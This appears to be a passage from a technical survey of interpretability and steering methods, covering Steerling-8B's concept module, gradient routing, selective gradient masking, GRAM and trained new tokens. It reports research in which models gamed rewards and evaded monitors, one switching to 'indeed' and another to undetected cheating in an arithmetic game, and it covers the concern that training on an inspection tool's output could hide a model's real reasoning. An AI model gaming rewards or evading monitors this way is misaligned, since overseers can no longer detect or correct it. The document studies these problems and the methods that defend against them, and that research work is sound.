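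The computing budgets the company lists for these comparisons run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of about 50, although it describes the evidence as covering more than three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets, and there is no matching model without concepts at that size. A curve fitted to the small models predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual error was 2.72. That is reasonably close for such a large extrapolation, but it shows only how models with concepts scale, not how much error the concepts add at 8 billion parameters.

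The overhead would also stop shrinking if the library had to grow with the model. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. Each labelled concept currently needs 4,096 parameters for detection and another 4,096 for its vector, so a million labelled concepts would need about 8.2 billion parameters, as many as all of Steerling-8B. The factorisation used for the discovered concepts could reduce that number, but the labelled vectors would then share fewer dimensions.

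### Do the labelled concepts do the work?

A short, tentative forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. It calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the output of the tool people use to inspect it. The danger is that the model learns to produce the expected readings while doing its real reasoning in ways the tool doesn't detect.

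Steerling-8B's concept module is described as a sparse autoencoder, but unlike a sparse autoencoder's features, its concepts are part of the sum that produces the model's logits. Changing one concept while keeping the rest fixed must therefore change the output, so the concepts have a causal effect in this narrow sense.

The objection is stronger if it concerns what the transformer has already done. The concept module receives $h$ after the transformer has finished its computation, and only divides up the result. A labelled concept could have an activation that matches its label perfectly but a vector so short that it hardly affects any word. It could also affect the right words because its activation carries information beyond the label. Guide Labs acknowledges this second possibility and says that a concept's calculated effect can be correct even when its description is incomplete.

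The company's published measurements don't directly address the forum post, but its release post offers a partial answer. There the company argues that editing concepts changes what the model does because most of the prediction passes through them, citing the 84 per cent share and the test without the residual. Both results are evidence against the idea that the residual produces most of the prediction, but neither rules out the possibility that the discovered concepts produce nearly all of it.

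Reporting the labelled and discovered shares separately would be a start. A better measurement would change only the labelled part and see how much the error in predicting ordinary text increases. If $E$ is that error, the two quantities to compare are

$$\Delta_{\text{remove}} = E(0,\hat u,\varepsilon) - E(\hat k,\hat u,\varepsilon), \qquad \Delta_{\text{label}} = E(k_{\text{true}},\hat u,\varepsilon) - E(\hat k,\hat u,\varepsilon)$$

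where $k_{\text{true}}$ is the labelled part computed from the true labels instead of the model's activations. The residual has to keep its original value, because recomputing it would cancel the change.

If $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ is close to zero, the labelled concepts contribute little and the objection is essentially right. If both quantities are large, the labelled concepts matter, but largely because their activations contain more information than the labels do. Guide Labs' case holds only if $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ is large and $\Delta_{\text{label}}$ is small. The labels for whole passages are too coarse for a fair test because they don't show which words express a concept, but the company made labels for individual tokens when it trained the model to respond to steering. It has also released the model's weights, so other researchers could measure at least $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$.

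## Setting a component's meaning by example

Steerling-8B needed labels for tens of thousands of concepts. A designer who wants to control only one or two can reserve a component for each and supply examples instead of a definition. But examples don't show exactly where a concept's boundaries are, so what else the component represents also depends on training.

### Routing examples to part of a network

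Normally every example can adjust every weight. Training works backwards from the error on each example to a gradient, which says how to change each weight to reduce that error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply parts of this calculation by a mask that depends on the example. In their code, a layer's output $a$ becomes

$$m \odot a + (1-m) \odot \text{stop}(a)$$

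where $m$ is the mask, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\text{stop}$ keeps a value the same but blocks its gradient. The two terms add up to $a$, so the prediction doesn't change. But where the mask is 0, the weights that produced those entries learn nothing from the example.

Suppose a model predicts some fact about viruses by adding two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each produced by a separate block of weights. The right value is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a-b)^2$. Both numbers start at zero and have the same gradient, so ordinary training raises each to 0.5, and deleting $b$ would leave half of the prediction. If the designer masks the gradient to $a$ on every example about viruses, $a$ stays at 0 and $b$ rises to 1, so deleting $b$ removes the whole prediction.

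Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the second half, and added a penalty on large values. They then trained a separate network to redraw every digit from the second half alone. This network could redraw 5 to 9 but produced almost the same picture for all the lower digits.

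Next they trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next token was "California", they let the gradient pass through only one entry of the vectors in layers 6 to 18. After training, they could make the model write about California by adding to that entry. The words most closely aligned with it also included "Oregon", "Texas", "Florida" and "Sacramento", although they had restricted the gradient only for "California".

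### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for this spread, in which the chosen part also learns related material that nobody labelled. They suggest that the labelled examples create features in the chosen part that are useful for a broader task, and that these features then help to predict related, unlabelled examples. This would reduce the error on those examples, so training would push the rest of the network less to learn the same thing.

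Absorption matters most when labels are incomplete. Suppose the designer has labelled only a share $p$ of the examples about viruses and trains on the rest as usual. Then $b$ learns from all of them and $a$ only from the unlabelled ones. If the two kinds are evenly mixed, training ends with

$$a = \frac{1-p}{2-p}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{2-p}$$

With half the examples labelled, deleting $b$ leaves a third of the prediction. Data filtering, which discards the labelled examples before training, would do worse because the model would still learn the whole fact from the unlabelled half, and there would be no separate block to delete.

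Cloud and colleagues compared these methods on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted the model to be bad at predicting stories that mentioned trees or forests, which made up a fifth of the total. When all of these stories were labelled, filtering was the hardest method to undo by retraining. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the model's ability to predict these stories than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at predicting the other stories.

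DEMix, a rival design, gave the labelled stories their own expert, but removing that expert worked only when every story was labelled. DEMix uses one expert per layer for each story, so the expert for labelled stories never helped to predict the unlabelled ones. This meant the second step of absorption couldn't happen, and the failure of removal in that case is good evidence for the proposed explanation.

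In a model with 700 million parameters, researchers routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "influenza", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so it did not remove virology cleanly. The researchers then briefly trained the model on general text to repair it, and retrained it on two virology examples to see how easily the knowledge came back. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text, but only 0.03 above on general text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement barely changed the virology figure (0.17), so the model had lost more than those words.

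### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, prepare the model for the deletion during training. They reserve a few neurons and attention heads in every layer and sort the training text into three groups:

| Training text | Weights used to predict | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | All | Reserved weights only |
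| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The model trains on ordinary text with the reserved weights switched off, so that setting them to zero after training disrupts it less. The method also blocks the gradients of the weights instead of the activations, which prevents some of the ways labelled text could still change the rest of the network.

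To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run they left 20 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio leakage:

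$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

Data filtering has 100 per cent leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With selective masking, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Absorption should make unlabelled Spanish change mainly the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish did change these weights much more than English did. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the other weights, so size doesn't fully explain the low leakage. They suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

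In a second experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, relying on Wikipedia's automatic topic labels, which contain real errors. A weak filter discarded only the biology articles, and a strict one also discarded medicine, chemistry and the environment. Among models that were equally good on general subjects, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Its final loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment was between those of the two filtered models. It therefore kept some of the knowledge of these neighbouring subjects that strict filtering loses, while learning less biology from the articles about them than the weakly filtered model did.

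Masking required about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same performance on general text. The masked model and the strictly filtered one both took 350 steps of retraining to relearn biology, while the weakly filtered model took 325 and a model whose knowledge was suppressed after training took 50. The masked model may have resisted relearning partly because it was slightly worse in general. In the later stages, it resisted relearning no better than a weakly filtered model that the researchers had stopped training early to match its general performance.

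These models were tiny by current standards, and the tests measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous. Biology also made up 3.7 per cent of the text, probably a larger share than a hazardous subject would.

### Larger models and blind spots

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested routing in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small removable module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. A developer could then switch on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

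At every size from 50 million parameters up, removing a module gave nearly the same result as filtering the subject out of the training data. Larger models lost more of the removed subject relative to an ordinary model of the same size, but Roland and colleagues point out that they were still better at it than smaller models.

GRAM has a narrower advantage over the simpler method of training a model on filtered data and then adding a LoRA adapter for each subject. That method worked about as well in the main tests, but GRAM did better when users needed several subjects at once and when half the training data had no labels. With those labels missing, GRAM also removed more than filtering did. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on GRAM, has not used it in its Claude models and warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

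In most of these tests, labels were missing regardless of content, so the unlabelled text resembled the labelled text, but real labels often systematically miss certain kinds of text. In the virus example, suppose $b$ has already reached 1 when training turns to a kind of text that the labels missed. If this text activates $b$ only to $r$, it leaves an error of $1-r$ for the whole network to learn from. At $r = 0.9$ there is little left to learn, but at $r = 0.2$ most of the learning can still happen outside the block.

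In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) test such blind spots in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. In one environment, a small model answers simple questions and can earn extra reward by adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". An automatic monitor flags all of these words except "indeed". When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" every time.

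Their method instead leaves the reward unchanged, so the model gains no reward by evading the monitor. The monitor is used only to choose which weights to update, with flagged answers updating a removable block. In all six small environments, flagging some forms of the unwanted behaviour was enough to suppress the others once the researchers deleted the block. They also penalised flagged answers that the model gave with the block switched off, so the suppression wasn't due to routing alone.

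They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on an arithmetic game that allows three kinds of cheating, only one of which the monitor could detect. Penalizing that kind eliminated it, but the model learned another and used it in about 26 per cent of attempts. With routing and deletion, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than before training. This is a good result for control, but it tests absorption only weakly because the undetected kinds of cheating never took hold during training, presumably since the detected kind still earned full reward. The block therefore had little to absorb.

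### New words for a finished model

A designer can also reserve a component in a model that has already finished training. In their paper on the limits of existing vocabulary, Hewitt and colleagues add a new token $w$ to a language model, freeze all its parameters, and train only the new token's vector $E_w$:

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt that contains the new word, $y_c$ is an answer that shows the desired behaviour, and $y_r$ is one that doesn't. The loss falls as $y_c$ becomes more likely relative to $y_r$. Nothing else in the model changes, so a prompt without the new word gets exactly the same response as before.

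In an experiment on response length, Hewitt and colleagues replaced "Ensure" with a trained word in instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". In their test, Google's Gemma model never met the length requirements when the instruction used "Ensure", but many of its answers did when it used the trained word.

Another new word stood for diversity. Its training examples came from a stronger model, which had seen its earlier answers to a question and had to give a different one. To test the word, the researchers asked Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries with probability

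$$1-\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{10} \approx 69\%$$

Gemma guesses 5 and 7 far more often than other numbers, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20 per cent chance of success. The new word made its guesses much more varied and greatly raised that chance.

These were demonstrations on a few tasks. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more systematically in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained one new word for each of seven behaviours in a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma, using 2,100 examples per word. The table shows how far each kind of prompt moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples, as a share of the gap between them. In the last two columns, the prompts use the model's own account of the new word's meaning in place of the word.

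| Behaviour | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The new words worked very well except for long answers. But another language model wrote the training examples from plain instructions such as "Be as concise as possible", so English could already express these concepts. On five subjects from AxBench, the new words scored 1.54 to 1.91 out of 2, and the written descriptions scored 1.72 to 1.92. A new word would be more useful for a concept that nobody can describe briefly.

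*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) reports that learning new words outperformed LoRA when both methods used the same data and training settings. LoRA might have done better with settings chosen for it.

### Asking the model what the word means

The most surprising result was that a model could often describe a new word after training only on examples of the behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, had a stronger model condense the replies into an instruction, and then gave Gemma the instruction in place of the word. On average, these instructions closed 83 per cent of the gap, compared with 92 per cent for the words themselves.

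A description can pass this test and still be wrong, because the test shows only that the description changes the measured quantity, not that it produces the same behaviour. Gemma's description of the word for wrong answers was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", and the condensed instruction was to reply with random words or strings of characters. The training examples, however, were supposed to be factually wrong. The instruction still closed 127 per cent of the gap, more than the word did, because a judge that rates only how wrong an answer is can give gibberish a high score.

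Gemma offered "lack" as one synonym for the word for single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym, which fits their view that people and machines divide up the world differently.

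Some of the other odd synonyms may simply be traces of the words the vectors started from. Each vector began as a copy of an ordinary word's vector, "accurate" for the three words about length and "single" for the other four. Gemma's synonyms for the short-answer word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate", and those for the word about "like" included "solitary", "lone" and "single". The synonyms for the word about "like" also worked poorly as instructions, with the best closing only 5 per cent of the gap.

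A new token can also acquire less meaning than its designer intends. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a token trained to represent a trait with the trait's ordinary English name. It measured how much each raised the odds that a model would prefer a reckless answer to a matched alternative. Before the researchers retrained the models, the English name multiplied the odds by at least 50. The token multiplied them by between two and five in one family of models and had no effect in another.

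### What each approach requires and allows

With both routing and new words, the designer doesn't have to define a concept, but someone usually has to think of it first to choose the examples. Hewitt and colleagues found a partial exception in their first paper. They had Gemma score its own answers and trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, so the model's preferences determined the examples. When they used the new word in place of "good" and asked for an "extremely" good answer, the average score was 3.8 out of 5. When they asked for an "extremely not" good one, the average was 3.2 and the model could refuse to answer, although the word had never appeared with "not" in training.

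Routing requires more decisions in advance than training a new word does. The designer has to choose the subject, the labels, and the size and location of the reserved part before the training that will teach the behaviour. Cloud and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to such choices. With a new word, someone can train it when it is needed and discard it if it fails.

In return, routing allows designers to remove knowledge, since deleting a block can take out knowledge that would need long retraining to restore. A new word leaves everything in the model, and anyone can choose not to use it. A word does allow flexible adjustment, because people can combine it with other words or negate it. But it can draw only on what the frozen network can already do, which may be why the word for long answers closed so little of its gap. Gemma's written description of that word did hardly better.

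Neither approach has a Backpack's guarantee about direction, because later layers process both a routed block's output and a new word's vector.

### When examples fit more than one concept

Any finite set of examples fits several concepts, and the model may learn one that often occurs with the intended concept instead. As with reasoning shortcuts, we can't tell which concept the model has learned from its success on the examples. A designer who routed "California" to remove only that state would also weaken what the model had stored there about Oregon and Texas. This spread to related material is useful when labels are missing, but harmful when the related material should stay.

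New words can pick up accidental features of their training prompts. Hewitt and colleagues first trained each word with a single phrase, "Give me a ... answer". With other phrasings, the words closed only 75 per cent of the gap on average. Training them with several phrasings, including negative ones, raised the figure to 96 per cent.

A property that correlates with the concept is harder to remove. In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues jointly trained words for short answers, answers with more numbers, and "likely" answers, to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Many of the likely examples were also short. The training set had 289 examples with requests for short, likely answers and only 78 with requests for likely answers with more numbers.

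When the researchers asked for a likely answer, 67 per cent of the results were likely, but 63 per cent were also short. When they asked for an answer that was both numerical and likely, only 4 per cent were short, so they argue that the word doesn't simply mean "short". But only 24 per cent of those answers were likely. Adding numbers may itself make an answer less probable, so the drop doesn't prove that the word relied on shortness. A better test would be to request likely answers of a fixed length, so that shortening them couldn't make them more likely.
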